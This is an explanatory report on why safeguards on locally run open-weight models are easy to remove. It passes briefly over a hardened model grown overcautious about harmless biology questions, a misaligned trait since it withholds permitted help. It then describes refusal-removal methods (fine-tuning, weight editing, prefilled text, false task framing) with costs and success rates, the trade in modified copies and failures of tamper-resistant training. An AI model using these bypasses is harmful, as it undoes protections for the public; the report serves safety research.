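# Can safety controls on locally run open-weight models be anything but voluntary?

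## What makes a safety control voluntary when a model runs on the user's own machine?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of billions of numbers called weights, which determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Developers set the weights by training the model on very large amounts of data. Most people use a model without having a copy of its weights. They type into a website or an app, which sends the request to a data centre and returns the answer. A model used this way is hosted, and the company that runs it is the provider.

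The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download. OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have done this with some of their models. Developers often keep the training data private, so "open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", but the downloader still gets a complete working copy of the model.

Local running means using a model on hardware the user controls, without sending requests to a provider. Much of the practice grew out of llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 so that Meta's LLaMA models would run on the processors and memory most computer owners already have. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026), the program loads the weights, manages memory and does the arithmetic for each token, the word or fragment of a word that a model produces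 at one step. None of that needs a connection to the company that trained the model.

People have ordinary reasons to run models on their own machines. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives the examples of researchers who anonymise radiology reports and lawyers who would risk a client's confidentiality by typing a case into a cloud service. Sokhansanj also argues that providers' restrictions tend to be too broad and block legitimate work on education or politics. A local model needs no internet connection, and no provider can alter or withdraw it.

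A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Most of the safeguards AI companies rely on are part of the service around the model, so they are absent when a user runs the model locally.

### One harmful request, hosted and local

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help breaking into a company's network. The provider knows something about this person from their account, which may have required payment details or proof of identity. A separate program, the input filter, checks the request before it reaches the model. If the request passes, the model may still decline, because its developer has trained it to turn down harmful requests (refusal training). If the model answers, an output filter checks the answer and can block it. The provider also keeps a log, where reviewers may find a pattern that no single request would reveal, and they can then ban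 the account. If they discover that a kind of wording gets past the filters, they can fix the fault for every customer at once.

When the same person sends the same request to a local copy, there is no account to ban and no filter unless the user installs one. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider filters well worth releasing alongside a model, but add that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. Nobody else can read the user's logs, if any exist. The developer may publish a corrected version, but the user can keep running the old one.

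Casper and colleagues illustrate the last point with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it gave up the ability to withdraw the model in this way. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and no reliable method exists for stopping the use of copies already made.

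Refusal training is the only one of the seven steps in the hosted route that comes with the download, because it is part of the weights, but the user can change the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, can weaken or erase refusals. It is one form of tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal signals so that its safeguards fail. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make this laborious.

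For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese model's weights from a public website and ran them on its own cloud-based servers, without contacting Z.ai's service. It measured how well the model's refusals withstood cleverly worded requests, and warned that users who host the model themselves can circumvent its safeguards however well those safeguards perform on such a test.

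### Three meanings of "voluntary"

People who call these safeguards voluntary may mean any of three things, and what a government could do about it depends on which one they mean.

A safety control can be voluntary in the sense that the developer may be free to decide whether a model gets one at all. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model CAISI tested, for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify the model almost without restriction. The article presents the delay as the company's own choice, which a rule governing releases could take away.

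In another sense, a safeguard is voluntary if the person who holds the weights can remove it with the resources they have, and technically binding if they cannot. An external filter is voluntary in this sense for nearly everyone who runs a model on their own machine, even if the developer had to include it.

In the remaining, legal sense, a safeguard is binding if the law punishes its removal or absence, however easy it is to remove. For example, the law requires manufacturers to fit seat belts and drivers to wear them, yet any driver can unfasten one in a second. The law works, to the extent it does, because police can see through the windscreen, but they have no such view of a model running in someone's study. A safeguard can also be hard to undo even though no law requires it. A developer under no legal duty may leave dangerous material out of the training data, and the user may then find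 the missing knowledge hard to put back.

### Removal cost, and who pays it

How firmly a safeguard technically binds a user depends on how hard it is to remove and on the user's skill and resources. An external filter is the easiest to remove, since the user can just not run it. Refusal training is harder to remove because somebody has to alter the weights without spoiling the model, which takes some skill and computing time. Developers have tried to make removal harder still with training designed to survive tampering and with filtered training data.

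However, each user doesn't have to remove the safeguard themselves. One person can remove it and upload the modified copy, which others only have to find and download. Thousands of such copies already circulate. A safeguard that takes $10,000 of expert work to defeat would bind almost everyone on the day of release, but if one expert had shared a modified copy within a month, it would then bind only people who don't look for one.

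We can therefore distinguish three kinds of user. The default user leaves the model as it came. Even a weak safeguard works on this person, so it can still prevent accidents, impulsive misuse and a good deal of harm to the users themselves. The downloader will use a modified copy but cannot or will not make one, so a safeguard binds them only while no good modified copy is available. The modifier has skill and money, and is bound only if removing the safeguard takes more work and money than the result is worth. The share of users in each group is uncertain. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle even to establish how widely people use open-weight models and for what.

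The user and the person who controls the hardware may also be different people. An employer can set up a laptop so that staff cannot install software, and a parent can lock a child's phone. A filter that the machine's owner could easily delete may then be hard for the employee or child to remove. Local safeguards come closest to hosted ones here, because someone other than the user holds the administrator's password, but this does not restrain users who bought their own machines.

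Rented computers fall in between, because the renter chooses the model and the software but a hosting company owns the hardware and can end the contract. Sokhansanj regards local AI as much harder to regulate than open models in data centres, because a data centre takes investment and has a physical presence that makes oversight easier, while a personal computer can run a model without anyone noticing.

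### How far open-weight models trail

Whether safety controls on open-weight models are voluntary matters because these models are only months behind hosted ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months. For most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

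The estimate rests on two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a technically minded novice could do to those that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released in February 2026. The second kind simulated whole attacks on a network. In one 32-step simulation, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

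Other measurements give similar gaps. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on cyber skills, and matched its overall ability to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Barry used a different index from UK AISI's, so the two figures do not show that the gap has widened. For general ability, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports an average lag of four months since January 2026 in *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*.

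Open models are probably further behind than these figures show. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest systems, which are then left out of the comparison. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the difference by almost a factor of two. When the frontier is moving fast, a lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in scores. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Moonshot AI's open-weight flagship scored 32.2 per cent in a joint British and American test, against an average of 76.2 per cent for top US models.

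Still, what a model can do matters more for safety than its rank. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview good enough at building cyberattacks that it gave access only to selected defenders. By late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. They acknowledge that defenders can use the model too. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI, which does not compete with Z.ai, also found strong abilities in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. In their study, GLM-5.3 could work out attacks on Firefox from security fixes that had not yet reached users, with about $1,000 worth of computing.

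### What fits on a home computer

Few people could run GLM-5.3 at home. Memory is the main obstacle, because a model's weights have to pass from memory to the processor repeatedly as it generates text. Programs such as llama.cpp reduce the load by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits but loses some accuracy. At four bits, a common choice, each weight takes half a byte, so a model needs half a gigabyte for every billion weights. The top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory.

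| Model | Number of weights | Memory at four bits per weight | RTX 5090 cards needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model of the original LLaMA type | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | One, with most of it free |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | about 16 GB | One |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | Five |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

The table counts only the memory needed for the weights, and a long conversation needs more. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network is active for any one token, so a user can keep the rest in cheaper ordinary memory. Even so, ZimaSpace's *Open Models Are Catching Frontier AI*, a hardware seller's blog post, notes that a home machine with 32 or 64 gigabytes of memory cannot comfortably run the full Kimi K3 model, even though its weights are published. CAISI used data-centre processors for GLM-5.2.

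Models that fit on a single card nonetheless trail the frontier by a fairly short time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090, then under $2,500, could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that a model about as capable as GLM-5.2 would fit on the same card in roughly 18 months. Osman has a business in local AI, which could encourage optimism, but this forecast is slower than Epoch AI's figure would suggest, since GLM-5.2 itself only matched the frontier of December 2025.

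For now, anyone who wants to run the most capable open-weight models has to buy or rent a server, and a company that rents out servers could be asked to keep records or refuse a customer. Running a model on a home computer would involve no such company. A Lawfare columnist considers the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable and urges governments to prepare for the day when everyone has a Mythos-class model at home.

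## What do the safeguards shipped with open-weight models achieve, and how often are they removed?

Developers who publish a model's weights usually train the model to refuse harmful requests, and some also publish an external filter that checks requests and answers. These safeguards are useful to people who want them, but anyone who doesn't can leave out the filter and look for a copy of the model that no longer refuses.

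### External filters

Most external filters are themselves language models, trained to classify text. Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe and identifies the kind of harm. Google's ShieldGemma, released in 2024, estimates the probability that a text breaks a given rule, so the operator can decide how cautious to be. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, applies a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language, so a school and a hospital can use the same filter with different rules. Meta and Google have also released filters that check images.

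Harm is often a matter of degree. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues had a model write harmful test questions for models and used Llama Guard to discard the harmless ones. Llama Guard gave a score of 0.93 to a question about intercepting someone's location from a phone network and 0.68 to one about treating strychnine poisoning without anyone noticing, with higher scores meaning more harmful. An operator who blocked everything above 0.7 would block the location question but not the strychnine one.

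A local user can choose not to run a filter, because the filter and the model are separate files and the model works the same without it. To use the filter, the user must download it and set up software that passes every request and answer through it. The filter also takes up memory and slows every reply, so even a user with no harmful purpose has some reason to go without it. Because filters are so easy to disable, Casper and colleagues leave them out of the 16 research problems they set for open-weight safety.

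### Refusal training

To train a model to refuse, the developer shows it many harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and adjusts the weights until the model tends to refuse such requests itself. The developer usually then trains it on pairs of answers to the same request, making the better answer more likely. Meta used both methods on its Llama 3 models. With enough examples, the model also refuses harmful requests that were not in its training. Because the refusals come from the weights, they work from the moment a user first starts the model, with no separate installation or extra memory.

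How much protection these safeguards give depends on the developer. Dombrowski and colleagues found that most Llama 3 models, as Meta released them, complied with fewer than 5 per cent of requests for help with biological weapons. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison, although it seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

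Legitimate security work is hard to separate from crime because maintainers and intruders both look for flaws in programs, and their requests to a model may read the same. A developer can train a model to refuse obvious crimes and still leave it helping with most of the steps, so for some models and subjects a user has few safeguards to remove.

### Who benefits from keeping the safeguards

Many of the reasons people give for running models locally are unrelated to safeguards. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run and adapt models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments closely.

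One member's software broke when a provider changed the underlying model without notice. Another used a model in therapy and needed to keep patients' words private. A third calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online service. Some members, though, objected to safeguards. They compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut", and they liked modified copies for writing horror stories and for erotic role-play. The study shows which motives exist among enthusiasts but not how common each one is, and its material predates all of today's leading open-weight models.

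A person who runs a model for privacy or to save money loses nothing by keeping its refusals, and may be glad of them. The therapist on the forum, for instance, has good reason to want protection against an answer that encourages self-harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also lists having a model that no provider can change as a benefit of open weights, and people who want that lose nothing by keeping the refusals either.

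Safeguards may also restrain people who have no firm view about them. Forum members complained of a steep learning curve, and one called installing a local model "a usability nightmare". Someone who has struggled to get a model running is unlikely to look for a different version unless the original has caused them problems. This argument is stronger for refusals, which are on by default, than for filters, which are usually off. Companies that make easy-to-install apps for running models could change that by including a filter that is on by default.

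Employers and parents can make a safeguard compulsory on machines they administer by routing every request through a filter that the user has no permission to remove. Lee and colleagues found forum members already selling businesses local models, set up to run on the company's own premises.

Unlike refusal training, a separate filter is unaffected by changes to the model. Businesses often fine-tune a model on their own documents or for their own tasks, and Dombrowski and colleagues warn, citing earlier experiments, that even harmless training examples can accidentally weaken its refusals.

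The share of users who keep a model's original safeguards is unknown. Lee and colleagues give no figure, and neither does 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of the trade in copies without safeguards. Download counts can't supply one, since one person may download a model many times or never use it. Many users plausibly keep the defaults, but that could mean nine in ten or only half.

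### What removal does to a model

Refusal training changes which requests a model answers but has much less effect on what the model knows. Dombrowski and colleagues showed this by measuring the two separately, before and after removing the safeguards. They tested ten models from two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights. They removed refusals in two ways, by fine-tuning and by editing the weights directly without further training.

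To measure knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons development but harmless in themselves, which models rarely refuse. To measure compliance, they put 1,111 openly harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks to each model, and had another AI system judge whether it had answered. They then multiplied the two results:

effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of harmful requests answered

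The "safety gap" is the increase in the product of knowledge and compliance when the safeguards are removed. In the Llama 3 family, knowledge of biology rose from about 55 per cent in the smallest model to about 85 per cent in the largest. Removing the safeguards did not significantly change that knowledge, but it raised compliance from mostly below 5 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. The table applies those two compliance rates to both the smallest and largest models to show the effect of size, although the measured rates varied between models.

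| Llama 3 model | Knowledge score | Product at 5% compliance | Product at 95% compliance | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion weights | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The two models look almost equally safe while their refusals are in place, but the larger one is far more dangerous once they are removed, because it contains more knowledge. A developer who tests only the finished model, with its refusals intact, will therefore miss most of the difference. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no sign in published documents that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed.

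Removing safeguards can make a model worse, but it doesn't have to, so poor quality can't be relied on to deter people from using modified copies. Fine-tuning typically made the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage in the larger models. Direct editing left the quality of answers almost unchanged.

The product is a rough measure, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. The knowledge questions have four possible answers, so a model that knew nothing would get about a quarter right by guessing. A model that picks the correct option may still be unable to guide someone through a real laboratory procedure. The compliance test did not check whether the answers were correct. The scores are better evidence that refusals hide a model's knowledge than of how much harm that knowledge could do.

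### What removal costs

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic recently removed the refusals from GLM-5.3, a large and capable model. This took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost roughly $4,400, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post on their results. They estimated that a team experienced in such work would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Both sums come to two dollars an hour, so they cover rented computing but not the pay of the people doing the work.

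GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 per cent of clearly harmful requests before the change and between 2 and 12 per cent afterwards, while doing no worse on science questions. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments.

The Anthropic team tested three ways of bypassing a model's safeguards in a simulated setting, trying each 50 times per variant. Changing the weights worked every time, controlling the text the model continues from worked in 92 per cent of attempts, and giving the model a false account of the task's purpose worked in 64 per cent. Anthropic's own hosted models refused when given the false account, and its service does not let customers use the other two methods. Running a model locally therefore makes its safeguards easier to bypass, even for someone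 who does not change the weights.

Vonk points out that Anthropic's argument for keeping weights out of reach is also an argument for depending on companies like Anthropic. The $1,200 figure is an estimate, whereas the $4,400 was the cost of an actual run. But the broad result fits what Dombrowski and colleagues found in older and mostly smaller models. Members of the public confirmed that removal was practical by posting modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, although Z.ai said it had used the two-week delay partly to strengthen the safeguards.

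$1,200 is not much for a company or a criminal group. It might be too much for a curious teenager, but not every user has to pay it. If a thousand people download one modified copy, the cost averages $1.20 each. They still need data-centre hardware to run GLM-5.3, so for most people the cost of renting it is now a bigger obstacle than the refusals.

### How modified copies spread

10a Labs, an AI security company, measured the extent of this sharing by searching Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, for entries dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. It used keywords in English, Chinese and Japanese and went through the output of 15 known producers. The search found 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sorted, rejecting about 30 per cent as irrelevant.

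That left 3,471 original modified models, whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately changed, and 8,164 compressed copies, which were modified models that someone had repackaged to run on ordinary hardware. The rest were datasets and mixtures of several models. Each original led to an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but the number varied widely. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 compressed copies.

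Making modified models and repackaging them are mostly separate activities. At least 1,055 accounts had published a modified model, and 61 per cent of those had published only one. Repackaging is far more concentrated, with three accounts producing 52 per cent of the compressed copies. They appear to repackage whatever others have published, and some take requests, but no coordination was observed. The site later removed one of the three accounts, which had published 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that copies made from its work persist elsewhere. Removing an original has even less effect once others have repackaged it. The few accounts that do most of the repackaging may be a better target for rules, but that question concerns the duties of hosting sites.

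Making modified models has also become easier. Until late 2025, it required a working knowledge of how language models represent information. Then someone published software that automated the process. The number of new originals rose from about 89 a month in the 22 months before the release to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

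Automation accounts for only part of the increase. The new software produced a little over half of the originals in the months after its release. Around 150 a month were made in other ways or with no method stated, still well above the earlier 89. Some of these may also have been automated, since 21 per cent of all originals carried no sign of how they were made. More people may also have become interested as open models improved.

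The figures have other weaknesses. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown. Different entries may contain the same weights, which would inflate the count. The search also missed private collections, direct downloads and Chinese hosting sites, which would lower it. An entry labelled as modified may not work well, either. 10a Labs cites an earlier study by Sokhansanj of 8,608 such models, which complied with 74.1 per cent of unsafe requests and refused or failed to answer the rest.

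### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a modified model. Chatbots made up 37 per cent, cybersecurity tools 16 per cent and document-processing programs 16 per cent. 10a Labs classed 411 applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, because they could serve either lawful or harmful purposes.

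The 25 per cent is a share of published applications, not of the people who use modified models. The malicious category covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards, which is not necessarily criminal. An AI system again did the sorting without a human check. Many of the applications are probably little used, since together they had about 11,600 stars, the marks GitHub users give to projects they like, or an average of seven each. However, the figure may miss some malicious tools, because a criminal with a working tool has good reason not to publish it.

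The number of applications grew from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before anyone had automated the removal of refusals, and coincided with the growth of a service that makes models easy to download and run. The instructions for 43 per cent of the applications mention that service, while those for 14 per cent mention downloading from Hugging Face directly. A single family of modified models, which the service offers in its standard catalogue, powers 30 per cent of the applications.

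Convenience seems to influence which models people use more than the number on offer does. This supports the argument that many users will stick with whatever is easiest, but that habit helps safety only while a modified copy is harder to get than the model that refuses. Many of the copies are also small enough to run easily. Models with three to eight billion weights, which run on many laptops, account for 41 per cent of the entries.

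Some people use modified models without downloading anything. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned a modified model and sells access to it online. 10a Labs also found 110 applications with links to the messaging service Telegram, where users can message a modified model. Users can therefore have the convenience of a hosted service without refusals, though these services at least have an operator whom the authorities could try to identify.

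There is less evidence of serious harm than of supply. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This is a fair point against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time to investigate a cyberattack, and if an attacker runs the model privately, no provider has a log that could link the attack to the model.

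## Can training make a refusal survive changes to the weights?

Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but it does not prepare the model for someone changing its weights afterwards. Tamper-resistant training tries to fix this by simulating the attack. The developer tampers with a temporary copy of the model, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same tampering would have less effect. After hundreds of rounds, the developer hopes to have a model that is useful as it stands but hard to modify for harmful purposes.

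All of this has to happen before release. A company that sells fine-tuning as a hosted service can screen its customers' training examples or repair a model that is unsafe after fine-tuning. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it.

### How TAR works

At least five research teams besides its developers have tested Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), so more is known about it than about most competing methods. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it to a Llama 3 large language model (LLM) with eight billion weights. They first posted the method in 2024 and revised it for a conference in 2025.

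The TAR researchers made two kinds of hardened model. One was meant to keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. The other was meant to lack knowledge useful for making weapons. They tried to erase that knowledge from the finished model, a technique called unlearning. In both cases, they started with an ordinary safeguard and then used TAR to make it resist tampering.

Each round of TAR includes simulated attacks of 64 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples. The aim of the whole procedure can be written in one line:

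minimise over θ: a × E[ T(attack(θ)) ] + b × R(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. T measures how unsafe the tampered copy is, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. R measures how much of its ordinary abilities the untampered model has lost. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two goals. Tamirisa and colleagues set a to 4 and b to 1 when they hardened a model against biology questions. Without R, the best solution would be to wreck the model, since random weights resist every attack.

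Solving this exactly would mean tracing how every original weight affects all 64 steps of an attack, which takes far too much computing. TAR approximates the solution by treating the attack as a fixed shift away from the original weights. It works out what small change would make the tampered copy safer and makes that change to the original.

The defence depends heavily on the choice of T. An earlier method rewarded the model for making the attacker's training go as badly as possible. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this disrupted the attack only for the first few steps, after which it proceeded normally. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the tampered copy would spread probability as evenly as possible across candidate next words. For refusals, T is low when the tampered copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer.

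### The original claim

According to *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the first version of Tamirisa and colleagues' paper claimed that TAR could resist attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported testing it against 28 attacks. The conference version claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports up to 26 attacks.

The main evidence comes from a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Like the knowledge questions that Dombrowski and colleagues used, they stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing any, and random guessing scores 25 per cent. The table gives the results for biology.

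| Model | General knowledge | Biology questions before tampering | Biology questions after tampering, average of 26 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Best earlier method tested | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Attackers recovered nearly everything that the earlier method had hidden, but on average they recovered little from the TAR model. However, six of the 26 attacks raised the TAR model's score above 50 per cent, and the most successful raised it to 68 per cent, almost the score of the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that some kinds of fine-tuning worked better than others against TAR, and expected that later work could easily fix these weaknesses. TAR also lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 12.6 percentage points.

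The results for refusals were much weaker. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time with the ordinary model and 61.7 or 63.9 per cent of the time with the TAR model (the paper gives both figures). The TAR model's conversation score had also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any tampering. So even the original evidence gave little reason to think that TAR could make refusals survive tampering.

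### What other researchers found

Qi and colleagues, of Princeton and Google, tested the version of TAR meant to remove biological knowledge. They first repeated three of the published attacks, running each five times with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run. The published scores were within the range they found, but the best run of each attack raised the model's score above 60 per cent. An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again, so the best run is a better measure of security than a typical one.

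Small changes to the training routine made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues looked into why and found that the model's error rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack, which could ruin the model before it relearned anything. Training that got past those steps went smoothly. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected the earlier method for a similar weakness.

TAR also had not erased the dangerous knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary biology text, of the kind its developers had wanted it to retain, and its score on the dangerous questions largely recovered. Since that text did not contain the missing knowledge, the model must still have had it. An earlier release of the TAR model scored above 45 per cent without any tampering when testers put the questions in a chat format and read the full answers. The next release no longer did this, but it had become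 overcautious about harmless biology questions.

RepNoise, a defence from another team, had similar problems. Its developers reported that a model protected by it still refused over 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues found that this result depended on chance and on the training program used, and that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples could bring back much of the harmful behaviour.

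Qi and colleagues also objected to how Tamirisa and colleagues had counted attacks. Of the 28 attacks in the first version, 20 were variations of one approach on the same data, while the most effective kind accounted for only two. Averaging over all 28 therefore made the defence look stronger than it was. Qi and colleagues would prefer claims like the ratings for burglar-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and buyers know that the rating doesn't cover other tools or a longer attempt.

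A later test suggests that TAR's apparent safety comes partly from damage to the model's general abilities. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) checked models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks. At each check, they multiplied a safety score (the share of dangerous biology questions the model got wrong) by a capability score (the share of general questions it got right). TAR ranked last of 11 models on this measure, which is high only when a model is both safe and useful.

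The model's average safety score of 0.917 is weak evidence of safety, because guessing would give 0.75 and the model was probably failing to give usable answers at all. Its capability score of 0.144 also suggests this. The best of the three hardened models in the test scored 0.321 overall and a similar Llama model without hardening scored 0.316, a difference that means very little with only 100 questions per test.

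### TamperBench

The tests so far used different models, attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Two imitate accidental damage from fine-tuning on harmless data, and the other seven are deliberate. For each combination of model and tampering, it tried 40 variations and kept the one that made the model most harmful.

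They also required that the tampered model lose no more than 10 per cent of its score on a test of general ability, so a model that began with 45 per cent had to keep at least 40.5. Without this condition, the search tended to produce models that complied but were nearly useless to an attacker, who wants a competent model as well as a compliant one. One model fell from 59 per cent to 18 on the ability test.

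The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and is based on another language model's assessment of whether each answer is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is. A refusal scores 0, and a detailed, persuasive answer scores close to 1. A model's score is the average over many requests, so 0.75 could mean that it answered three-quarters of them fully, or that it answered all of them moderately well. As in the tests by Dombrowski and colleagues, nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

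All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the worst kind of tampering. Models with seven or eight billion weights and no special hardening scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

Five of the 21 models were hardened versions of the same Llama 3 model, each made by a different method. Hossain and colleagues used the weights published by each method's inventors, so mistakes in recreating the methods cannot explain the results. The original Llama model had a worst score of 0.88. TAR lowered this by 0.12, the clearest improvement of the five. However, the TAR model scored 18 per cent on the general ability test before any tampering, against about 45 per cent for the original. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient marking raised the score to only 24 per cent.

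Hossain and colleagues then recreated seven defences and applied each to three models. Four of the seven made almost no difference to average harmfulness on the two models that had already had refusal training. Two others ruined the Llama models' general ability and still left them harmful after tampering. TAR helped a little on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some defences did better against a much milder attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2 per cent of the examples were harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07, but it reduced another model's score only to 0.41. Against the full attack, harmfulness scores were 0.82 or higher whatever they tried.

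Most of the models in TamperBench are small. Hossain and colleagues ran a few attacks on ordinary models with 32 and 70 billion weights. These attacks scored between 0.86 and 0.93, so size alone does not seem to help. None of their hardened models had more than eight billion weights, so it is unknown whether hardening would work better on a model the size of GLM-5.3.

### Claimed steps and measured steps

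According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while outside testers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps. Part of this gap could be due to the different units, because a single step may use dozens of examples.

Both figures for TAR are in steps, and the gap is large. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested TAR and nine other defences by counting the steps needed to bring a model above 60 per cent on the biology questions. At four of the five training speeds they tried, the TAR model passed 60 per cent after 66 to 126 steps. At the slowest speed it had not done so after 510 steps, but an attacker would have no reason to choose that speed.

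An undefended Llama model took 10 to 30 steps at the same four speeds, although it started from a higher score. TAR therefore made the attack take roughly three to seven times as many steps, still far fewer than 5,000. Only one of the ten defences, a model trained on filtered data, lasted clearly longer.

The number of training steps is a poor guide to the time and money an attack takes. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but they consider it unclear how big.

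### Hardened models that fail without retraining

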